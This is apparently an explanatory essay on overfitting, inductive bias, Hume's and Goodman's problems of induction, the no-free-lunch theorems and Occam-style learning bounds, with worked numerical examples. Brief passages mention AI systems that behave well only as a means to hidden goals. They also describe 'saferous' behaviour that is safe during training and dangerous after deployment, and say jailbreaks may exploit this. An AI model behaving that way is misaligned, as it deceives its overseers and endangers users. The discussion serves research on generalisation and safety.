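# Does training select models that overfit? Inductive bias and the problem of induction

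## What overfitting is and why a training score cannot rule it out

A system overfits when it does much better on the examples it learned from than on new examples from the same source. Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone trained a large neural network, and they usually advised keeping a model small relative to its data. Despite this advice, modern neural networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Such a network could fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would give bad answers on new data. Yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Why they do is partly a statistical question and partly a very old philosophical one about what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The question also bears on a dispute in AI safety over whether training is likely to produce systems that behave well only as a means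 to hidden goals.

### Learning from examples

Supervised learning starts from *training data*, which are pairs of an input and its correct output, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it, or a stretch of text and the word that comes next. The learner has to use these pairs to produce a *function*, a mapping from inputs to outputs, that also gives the correct output for other inputs. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed operation to the result. The multipliers in those sums are the *weights*, and training changes them. A *weight setting* assigns a value to every weight and so determines the network's function. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units along with all their connections changes the setting but not the outputs.

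The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, such as the average squared distance from the right answers. *Gradient descent* lowers the training loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights. At each step, the algorithm calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a random part of the data at each step.

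Suppose a spring stretches by one centimetre for each kilogram hung on it, and someone carelessly measures the stretch at loads of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg. The readings are 0.1, 0.7, 2.4, 2.6, 4.3 and 4.9 cm. A model with a single weight w predicts a stretch of w times the load. At w = 0, its mean squared loss is 9.25. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 raises w to 0.18 after one step, 0.33 after two and 0.98 after twenty. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.087 at w = 1, where the remaining loss is due to measurement error.

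The aim of such a model is to *generalise*, that is, to do well on data that played no part in training, rather than to recover the six readings already on paper. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard way to make this precise. In this framework, training examples and new examples come independently from one unknown source. The training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, the true risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them. The true risk cannot be calculated without knowing the source, so practitioners estimate it using examples held back from training, called *test data*.

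### A line and a polynomial

The line with w = 1 misses all six readings. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients to adjust, and one such polynomial passes through every reading.

| Load (kg) | Reading (cm) | Line (cm) | Degree-five polynomial (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 4.9 |
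| 0.5 (new) | true stretch 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.425 |
| 4.5 (new) | true stretch 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.425 |

At half a kilogram the polynomial predicts a negative stretch, meaning that a small weight would make the spring shorter. The arithmetic is correct, but the readings fall above and below the true line, so a curve that passes through all of them has to swing, and this one swings widely near the ends of the range. A little further out, at 6 kg, the line predicts a stretch of 6 cm and the polynomial predicts −15 cm. Anyone who judged by training loss alone would still pick the polynomial, because its loss is zero and the line's is 0.087.

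With one more coefficient, infinitely many curves fit all six readings exactly. If c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5) is added to the degree-five curve, where x is the load and c is any number, the new curve still passes through every reading because the added product is zero at each of the six loads. Between those loads, the predictions depend on c. With c = −1, the prediction at half a kilogram is 14.3 cm. With c = −0.0626, it is 0.5 cm, which is right, but the same curve overshoots by 1.85 cm at 4.5 kg. The training loss is zero for every value of c, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

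The seven-coefficient model is *overparameterised*, meaning it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training data. A network that fits every training example, including those with wrong labels, is an *interpolating* network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, starts from a similar polynomial and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of x. When the data fall on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients still fit perfectly. Training selects the straight line because it has the lowest penalty, and that penalty was Wilson's choice rather than something supplied by the data.

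A good model need not even have a low training loss. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) construct a deliberately artificial linear problem in which, over a range of sample sizes, every good predictor that is a weighted sum of the training inputs fits the training data worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero, produces predictors that are weighted sums of the training inputs.

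### Three things called overfitting

A learner can store its whole training set, errors included, and still predict tolerably well. To *memorise* is to store the answers to particular training examples without a rule that covers new ones, and the nearest-neighbour method comes close to doing only that. It keeps every training example and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored one, so its training error is zero by construction. If the stored labels are correct and similar inputs mostly share a label, this does no harm. Even wrong labels do limited harm. Ranade and Sahai note that, with enough data, the method's error rate approaches roughly twice the lowest rate that any method could reach. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, in the training data and the new data alike, the method disagrees with about 9.5% of new labels, while the best possible rule disagrees with 5%.

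The polynomial has a different problem: it fitted the measurement errors, which made its predictions for new loads worse. Fitting noise in a way that raises test error is what most people fear when they hear the word "overfit", but even here the term is used inconsistently. The philosophical abstract *What is overfitting?* (2021) separates a concept based on the gap between training and test error from a second one, on which a model overfits if a simpler model would have generalised better. On that account, some of the surprise at networks that fit noisy data and still predict well comes from switching between the two concepts. The gap is the safer definition because it needs no measure of simplicity. But a model with a gap is not necessarily a bad one, since a network with no training error and 3% test error may be the best available.

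A learner can also pick up a rule that works only under the conditions of training. Suppose the spring begins to deform above 5 kg, so that an 8 kg load stretches it by 12 cm, while the straight line predicts 8 cm. The line does as well on new loads below 5 kg as on the old ones, so it did not overfit in either of the senses above, and no amount of test data from that range would expose the error. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, describes a dog that sits when its owner says "sit" but ignores the same word from anyone else, and calls that overfitting too. But if the dog always obeys its owner, it will pass every new test the owner gives it. Both failures are *out of distribution*, meaning they show up on data from a different source, or under different conditions, than the training data.

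### Why statisticians expected large models to fail

The classical expectation rests on an identity that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought to neural networks. Imagine repeating the spring measurements many times, with new errors each time, and refitting the model to each batch. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average prediction and the truth. *Variance* measures how far the predictions scatter around their own average from batch to batch. For squared error,

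average test error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise term is the error in the new readings themselves, which no model can remove.

For the spring, the line (with slope and intercept both free) and the degree-five polynomial can both represent the true relation, so their predictions are right on average and they have no bias. But at half a kilogram the polynomial's variance is more than six times the line's: about 2.5 times the variance of a single reading, compared with 0.4 times. A model that always predicts 2.5 cm, whatever the readings, has no variance but is badly biased at most loads. Geman and colleagues described the tradeoff in a phrase that others took up: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." One therefore expects the best compromise to lie between the extremes. As model size increases, test error should fall while bias shrinks and then rise as variance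 becomes dominant, forming a U-shaped curve.

A second line of theory led to much the same advice by measuring *capacity*, the flexibility of a whole class of models. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some model in the class reproduces the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can separate any labelling of three points that do not lie in a row, but every set of four points has a labelling that no line can separate, so their VC dimension is three. If a class can reproduce any labelling of the training examples, a perfect training score is no evidence that the chosen model will predict new examples well. When capacity is low relative to the number of examples, training error and true risk are probably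 close for every model in the class at once, so the training score can be trusted.

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) closely tied a network's VC dimension to its number of weights. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they derived a rule of thumb that 90% accuracy takes about ten times as many training examples as weights. An overparameterised network has more weights than training examples, so it has less than a tenth of the data this rule recommends.

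These results do not prove that big networks must overfit. The capacity theorems give upper limits on the gap. When the class is too rich, the limit is too loose to guarantee good performance, but the network may still perform well. Baum and Haussler also proved that with too few examples, any learning algorithm will do badly on some sources of data. That result concerns the worst source, and photographs or sentences may be nothing like it. The bias-variance identity doesn't show that big networks must overfit either. As Neal points out, the fact that two terms are added together does not mean that one must rise when the other falls. In Neal's own experiments, both bias and variance fell as networks grew wider. Geman and colleagues had seen variance dip in their largest networks for handwritten digits, and had attributed it to convergence problems and to stopping the training early.

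Caruana, Lawrence and Giles reported similar early evidence in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*. They fitted polynomials to 21 noisy points from a sine curve. Degree 2 was too inflexible, degree 10 fitted well and degree 20 overfitted badly, as textbooks predict. They then trained small networks on the same points by gradient descent, and a network with 151 weights, about seven per data point, did not overfit significantly. On seven larger problems, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three, and only slightly. Caruana and colleagues often relied on stopping training early, so these results do not show that large networks avoid overfitting however long they are trained. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, later found that test error can fall a second time as models grow past the size needed to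 fit their training data exactly. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so limited capacity does not explain why they generalise.

Bias and variance are still useful for telling failures apart. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most of the accuracy lost on out-of-distribution data came from higher bias, while variance rose relatively little. Fitting the noise in one particular sample would mainly increase variance. A network that makes the same errors whichever sample it was trained on has learned something that holds for the source of those samples but fails elsewhere.

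### What "training selects" means

Gradient descent adjusts one weight setting step by step, and the final setting depends on the starting point and on the slope of the loss along the way. Settings that fit the data perfectly but lie off that path play no part in the process, however many there are. People often say that training "selects" a model, but gradient descent does not score a list of candidates and draw one from the winners.

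Even with only two weights, models that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts the price of a basket as a times the number of apples plus b times the number of pears, and the only training example is one apple and one pear for 2 euros. Every setting with a + b = 2 fits perfectly. Since the example contains one of each fruit, gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 0, it ends at a = 1 and b = 1. If it starts at a = 1 and b = −1, it ends at a = 2 and b = 0. Both runs end with zero training loss, but the second model predicts twice the price for an apple that the first does.

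In a real network, the training algorithm and the number of layers can matter as well as the starting point. Caruana and colleagues trained the same kinds of network with conjugate gradient, a faster algorithm, and got significant overfitting where ordinary gradient descent had given little. Conjugate gradient also reached a lower training error, so the two algorithms were not compared at equal training scores. The scores are closer to equal in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in ICLR's *How does the inductive bias influence the generalization capability of neural networks?* They trained convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, to reproduce their input, using a single image of a handwritten 7. Shallow networks learned to copy any input, while a 20-layer network learned to output the 7 for any input, and both behaviors are consistent with the one training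 example.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well (it is unrelated to bias in the statistical sense above). The part that comes from the optimiser, without being written into the loss, is *implicit bias*. The part that comes from how weights map to functions, whatever the optimiser, is *architectural bias*. Adding layers in the copying experiment changed both that mapping and the route gradient descent took, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Large networks in general raise the same question of what determines which weight setting training reaches, among all those with equal training scores.

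## The problem of induction and the no-free-lunch theorems

When two models fit the data equally well, like the two that priced apples differently, any reason to trust one over the other must come from outside the data. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that neither logic nor experience can supply such a reason, and computer scientists later proved a mathematical counterpart to part of his argument.

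### Hume's fork

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume used bread as an example. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. This step from observed cases to unobserved ones is called *induction*. Hume agreed that people reason this way, and thought that only "a fool or madman" would refuse to learn from experience. He asked what argument supports this step, and thought there were only two kinds of argument to consider.

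Logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past. It can prove only what would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in Hume's example of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Experience cannot show it either. Arguing that nature will stay regular because it has been regular so far already assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which Hume called "going in a circle".

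Henderson points out in *The Problem of Induction* that the common summary of the fork as "deductive or inductive" needs some care. A valid deduction can reach a conclusion about tomorrow's bread if one of its premises is a claim about how the world works, but then that premise needs support. Hume's argument rules out a proof without such a premise. Henderson also describes a possible escape, which is that logic might show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, even if it can't show that it certainly will. One natural way to get such a probability is to count the possible cases, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives the result of that count.

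According to Hume, habit leads people to expect bread to nourish them. After they have seen two things together often enough, seeing one makes them expect the other. In machine learning terms, habit is an inductive bias. It explains why people make the prediction but gives no reason to think the prediction is true.

### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even a guarantee that the future will resemble the past would not produce a prediction. Call an object *grue* if it is green and first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before 2030. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If emeralds continue to be green, one that a miner digs up in 2031 will be green, but if they continue to be grue, it will be blue.

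The natural objection is that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. The companion word "bleen" means blue if first examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's remedy was to allow induction only on "projectable" predicates, roughly those people have a history of using for predictions. This describes human practice well, but it doesn't explain why the practice should work.

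So the data do not determine in which respect the future will resemble them. The same problem arises with the six spring readings, since many curves pass through them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version for AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people use the system, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Because E holds throughout training, a model trained on safe responses is also trained on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety training, work by changing such a condition.

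### Counting the functions that fit

Computer scientists ran into the problem when they tried to write programs that learn categories from examples. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that such a program needs a bias, meaning some basis for preferring one rule to another besides agreement with the data. A program without one would consider every possible rule and discard only those that the examples contradict. For every remaining rule that puts a new case inside the category, another would exclude that case and agree on everything else. The program would have no grounds for classifying the new case, and Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, concluded that it could only guess. The language in which a program has to state its rules is one source of bias, but a program with the wrong language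 cannot express the right rule. Utgoff and Mitchell proposed letting the program extend its language, using further knowledge to select which extensions to try.

Mitchell's point becomes a theorem once the rules are counted. Ebtekar and colleagues state it for n possible inputs and k possible labels, when the learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs and m is less than n:

- exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data;
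- at any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give any particular label.

A function from n inputs to k possible labels is a list of n labels, one for each input. The data fix m of these labels. Each of the other n−m can be any of the k labels, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Choosing a label for one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of these functions, whichever label is chosen. So for each label, exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data assign that label to the unseen input.

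Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate a no-free-lunch result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds faces four possibilities for the remaining two. Whatever that person predicts, both predictions are right in one of the four possibilities, one is right in two, and neither is right in the last, so the average error is one half. A learner that reverses every pattern it finds has the same average error.

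In the best-known *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible targets. The theorem also covers cases where the inputs determine the labels only with some probability. It holds for some measures of error, such as the number of wrong labels, but not for all. Under squared error, for example, a learner that always guesses a number in the middle of the range does better on average than one that always guesses an extreme number.

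Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to *cross-validation*, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. It holds back part of the training data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that does best on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" follows the same steps but keeps the method that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two procedures do equally well, yet Wolpert doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation. The preference for cross-validation must rest on an assumption about which targets are likely, and according to Wolpert nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

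### An example with nineteen numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case in arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so that 20 counts as 1 and −1 counts as 18. The inputs and labels are both the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x and answer 0. But the cubic

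x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19)

fits as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed inputs.

| Input | f(x) = x | Rival cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (seen) | 4 | 4 |
| 8 (seen) | 8 | 8 |
| 11 (seen) | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

The two functions disagree at all sixteen unseen inputs. They are two of the 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions that fit. About 15 quintillion of these give f(0) = 0, and exactly as many give f(0) = 9.

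To avoid favouring any function, a learner might start with a uniform *prior*, a weighting of hypotheses fixed before the data arrive. Here it gives all 19^19 functions the same weight. Each observation removes the functions that disagree with it and leaves the rest equally weighted, so the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 at the start and still 1/19 after the three observations. More data would not help. Suppose the learner sees ten inputs, each with a label equal to the input. Under the uniform prior, the chance that any straight line would fit all ten observations was about one in 17 billion. Even after seeing them, the learner gives only a 1/19 chance that the next label will equal its input.

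Testing on fresh data doesn't solve the problem of induction. Suppose we pick a function uniformly at random from those that fit the training data, check it against some held-out inputs, and repeat until one passes. That function labels the training and held-out inputs correctly, but its labels everywhere else are still random. Held-out tests are informative in practice because the candidates people test don't come from a uniform draw.

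The classical advice to use a small class of models leaves open which small class to choose. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and nineteen of them fit the three observations. These are x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11) for c from 0 to 18. Their predictions for f(0) are 0, 9, 18, 8 and so on, with each of the nineteen possible labels appearing exactly once, so restricting the learner to degree three or less doesn't narrow down f(0) at all. There are only 361 straight lines, and just one fits. But there are also 361 polynomials that begin with x³ − 4x², and the rival cubic is the only one of those that fits.

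The second class feels like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the answer they wanted, but the two classes are equally good when measured by size. A low degree is also not always the right preference. The function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, yet no straight line comes close to it. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, learning theory gives a reason to use a small class but no way to choose which one. A small class keeps training error close to true risk, but both can be high. When the target is picked at random, a small class rarely fits the data, so its training error is already close to chance.

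### Why past success cannot be the root justification

People have met many problems in which simple rules, such as straight lines, held, so they reasonably expect the next problem to be similar. Ebtekar and colleagues respond to this defence of straight lines by applying the counting theorem a second time. Suppose a learner faces N problems in turn and, generously, that it sees the whole correct function after each of the first m. Treat each of the k^n possible functions as a single label and the problem's position in the series as the input. The theorem then applies with N inputs and k^n labels. Whatever the first m functions were, each of the k^n functions comes next in the same number of possible continuations, k^((N−m−1)n).

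In the example with nineteen numbers, a thousand earlier problems might all have had the answer f(x) = x. There are still about 2 × 10^24 candidates for problem 1,001, and counting them gives no reason to prefer any one. To learn from the earlier problems, however many there are, the learner needs a prior expectation that problems resemble one another, which is the assumption Hume asked about. *The Frame Problem in Quantitative Practice* (2026) makes the same point about statistical methods in general, arguing that any procedure for deciding when a method is adequate is itself something that someone had to choose.

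Evolution is a plausible explanation of where human biases came from, but it needed an initial bias, which came from physics and not from selection. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution could have given people a good bias without any starting assumption. In an infinite population, each creature's genes fix a function from the nineteen numbers to themselves. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures that answer x survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has the right answer to all three. But if the original population contained all functions equally, only 1 in 19 of these survivors gets through a new input on day four. Selection here has the same effect as data on a uniform prior, because it removes the functions that fail and leaves the rest as they were. Actual evolution presumably did better because it did not start from a uniform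 population, since molecules form some simple mechanisms far more readily than arbitrary ones.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed a way to use past success without arguing in a circle. In *meta-induction*, a predictor tracks the record of every method it has access to and gives more weight to those that have done well. In the long run it does about as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that this advantage comes from correlations among the errors of different methods, and that Schurz favours a particular prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. Even if Schurz is right, meta-induction is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best available method, so it won't beat chance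 if none of those methods does.

### What the theorem assumes

All these counts give every function the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. If every label at an unseen input is equally likely whatever the learner has seen, no learner can beat chance. The theorem is therefore compatible with successful learning in a world where that assumption is false. It shows that a learner with no preference among the functions that fit the data cannot generalise, and that a learner with a preference does well only where that preference suits the target.

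Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not claim that real problems follow a uniform distribution. He replies to critics that rejecting the uniform distribution does not favour any algorithm, because a non-uniform distribution could just as well suit a rival. In his view, anyone who wants a formal justification for their method must argue for a distribution that suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof. In their view, Wolpert has not justified his uniform weights, and it isn't even clear what it would mean for learning problems to occur in the universe with definite probabilities.

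Part of the result holds without assigning weights to possible targets. For any learner and any set of training examples that leaves some inputs unseen, there is a target that agrees with the examples but differs from the learner's prediction on every unseen input. The learner fails on this target, while another learner that simply outputs the target succeeds. So there is no universal learner that takes only data as input and does well wherever some other learner could. This is enough to show that every learner that takes only data as input has an inductive bias.

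Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take both data and a model supplied by the user, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses or a prior over them. Learning theory can show that such a method does well relative to that model. Cross-validation is then better than anti-cross-validation, given the user's chosen assumptions. They connect this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume, which is that although every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A chemist and a botanist can each rely on modest assumptions about their own subject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that those assumptions need support too, so the sceptic can object that the justification never ends, rather than that it is circular.

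This defence does not apply easily to large neural networks. The user chooses an architecture, but that choice alone does not exclude functions that fit the training data and fail everywhere else. Architectural or implicit bias must favour the functions that generalise, and nobody supplied that bias as an explicit hypothesis about photographs or sentences.

Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalise Goodman's riddle and that researchers wrongly trace them to Hume. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect them to the deductive side of Hume's fork, since the theorems concern what one can prove without assumptions about the world. The rival cubic is closer to grue than to poisonous bread, because it continues the data by a definite rule, though not the one most people would pick. The theorems themselves contain nothing like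 Hume's charge of circularity, which arises only when someone appeals to past success.

### Real data are compressible

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) use measurements to argue against the uniform average. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. Almost all possible data are incompressible because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−99) programs that are at least 100 bits shorter. The chance that a uniformly drawn string can be shortened by at least 100 bits is therefore less than one in 10^29.

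Unlike labels drawn uniformly at random, real labels can often be compressed. A label with two possible values normally takes one bit to write down. If a trained network gives the correct value a probability of 0.9, a standard coding method needs only about 0.15 bits for that label, averaged over a long list. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried well below the plain encoding, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network and the decoding program. They did the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs. They could therefore reject with extreme confidence the hypothesis that these labels were drawn uniformly at random.

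They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are uniformly random, then with high probability no classifier with a description much shorter than the list of labels can do appreciably better than chance, even on the labels it was fitted to. This limit doesn't apply to a network large enough to memorise the labels, because its description is long. The theorem connects learning to compression, because a classifier that has a short description and predicts well is a way of compressing the data.

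Goldblum and colleagues also argue that networks are biased towards compressible data. They rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them, and the networks still generalised. They also found that untrained language models with random weights assign higher probability to continuations that make a number sequence simple. If real problems tend to have low complexity and networks are biased towards it, one kind of network can succeed at many tasks, and the average over all conceivable tasks is of little use to an engineer.

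A defender of Hume can accept all these measurements. Goldblum and colleagues compressed datasets that already existed. Like the prediction about bread, the prediction that the next dataset will also be compressible is based on past cases. The results would have been the same if all datasets collected before 2030 were compressible and none collected later were. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection with their theorem about earlier problems, and they also ask in which language the data are supposed to be simple. Their own proposal rests on Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to predictions from shorter programs.

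Explaining why networks generalise is an empirical task, and it assumes induction, as all science does. A physicist can explain the tides without first proving that gravity will still work tomorrow. Measurements of data and networks therefore count as evidence here, though the evidence that the data have structure is stronger than the evidence about the networks. Compressing a dataset's labels shows directly that they have structure, whereas an untrained language model's preference for simple number sequences is only indirect evidence of which function gradient descent will find.

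## Attempts to justify a preference for simple hypotheses

A learner needs some preference among the hypotheses that fit its data, and the most popular proposal is to prefer simple ones, a principle philosophers call Occam's razor. Several theorems from computer science seem to justify this preference. Critics accept the mathematics but argue that the proofs depend little on simplicity and that the same theorems would support very different preferences.

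### A bound for short hypotheses

The best-known argument goes back to a 1987 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. In a common version, the learner gives every hypothesis a weight P before seeing any data, and the weights add up to at most one. Then n independent examples arrive. With probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis that makes no mistakes on those examples has a true error rate of at most

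(ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / n.

The proof uses the fact that a hypothesis with error rate e gets all n examples right with probability (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en). If e is larger than the bound, this probability is less than P·d. Since the weights P add up to at most one, the chance that any hypothesis with an error rate above its bound gets all n examples right is at most d.

The bound becomes a form of Occam's razor if a hypothesis with a description of L bits gets the weight 2^−L. (These weights add up to at most one if no complete description is the beginning of another.) Suppose there are 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and d is 0.05. For a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.7%. For a lookup table that stores 10,000 answers, it is (6,931 + 3)/10,000, or about 69%, which is useless because a coin flip is wrong only half the time.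 A large network with ten million weights at 16 bits each takes 160 million bits to write out in full, so its bound is far above 100% unless someone finds a much shorter description.

### The same bound for complicated hypotheses

Description length entered this calculation only through the choice of weights, and the proof works for any weights that the learner fixes in advance.

| Hypothesis with no training errors | Weight fixed before the data | Bound on its error |
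|---|---|---|
| 100-bit rule | 2^−100 | 0.7% |
| 10,000-bit table | 2^−10,000 | 69% |
| The same table, as someone's favourite | 2^−100 | 0.7% |
| One of 1,000 million-bit programs, picked by lottery | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |

The third row makes sense because someone who writes down 10,000 answers before seeing the data and gets them all right probably knows something. The bound doesn't support the same conclusion about a table chosen after seeing the data, because one of the 2^10,000 possible tables will fit any set of labels.

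Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* builds an objection on this freedom. An "Occam algorithm", as Blumer and colleagues define it, searches only a limited number of the simplest hypotheses. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem for an algorithm that searches the same number of the most complex ones. If the original theorem justifies Occam's razor, the new one justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complexity. Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with a set of very long programs. The bound depends on the number of programs in the set, not their length, so a random set of the same size would do as well.

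In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) defend Occam algorithms against this objection. They point out that there is often no most complex hypothesis, since anyone can lengthen a program by adding useless instructions. They admit that this does not justify Occam's razor, because a critic only needs some small set of hypotheses chosen on grounds other than simplicity.

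Their better reply is that a small set helps only if it contains the target or something close to it. A thousand million-bit programs chosen at random will almost certainly all fail on the training data, so the bound applies to none of them. Choosing a small set that works requires some prior knowledge of the target. A learner who knows nothing can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits. If the target has a description, this search will eventually include it.

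This is an advantage over the lottery, but other orderings share it. Suppose someone shuffles the list of all programs and gives the program in position k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). These weights add up to one, and a search down the list also eventually reaches every program. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other numbering with a starting point could in principle replace description length. They conclude that Occam algorithms are justified pragmatically, as a convenient way to organise a search, but that this is no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that no logical argument "can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

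### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, but not for simple individual hypotheses. The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, though for a finite class the number of rules is enough to show the idea. Suppose we have 10,000 examples and choose the rule with the fewest training errors from a class of 1,000 yes-or-no rules. With 95% probability, its true error rate is within about 4.6 percentage points of that of the best rule in the class. With a million rules the margin grows to 5.9 points, and with all 2^10,000 lookup tables it exceeds 100 points.

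These margins hold for any source of data, but they are added to the error rate of the best rule in the class. With a margin of 4.6 percentage points, the chosen rule is wrong at most 6.6% of the time if the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, and at most 49.6% if the best rule is wrong 45% of the time. Sterkenburg therefore treats the argument as advice about means and ends. Someone who wants a strong guarantee should express their assumptions as a small class, but the class must still contain a good rule, so what they already know about the problem limits how small it can be.

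Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer this kind of justification for standard learning algorithms. It is relative to a model that the user supplies, and it supports the claim that if the model contains a good rule, the algorithm will probably find one that is nearly as good.

That concedes a good deal to Hume, who wanted a reason to believe the "if" part, and no theorem provides one. All the bounds so far also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which is close to what Hume said nobody could prove. If emeralds turned out blue from 2030, that assumption would be false, but no theorem would be contradicted.

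Many Bayesians took a similar position long ago. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), they hold that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and a fixed rule for updating them, but leaves open which prior to start from. Any prior then suits some circumstances and not others. Solomonoff induction is an attempt to find a prior without that limitation.

### Solomonoff induction

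Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to give some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The data are a sequence of bits, and the learner has to give a probability for the next one. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of random coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output starts with the sequence x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so

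M(x) = the sum of 2^−L over all programs whose output starts with x,

where each program counts only up to the last bit that the computer needs to read before it has printed x. After seeing x, the learner gives the next bit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. Short programs dominate the sum, which is why people read the prior as a version of Occam's razor.

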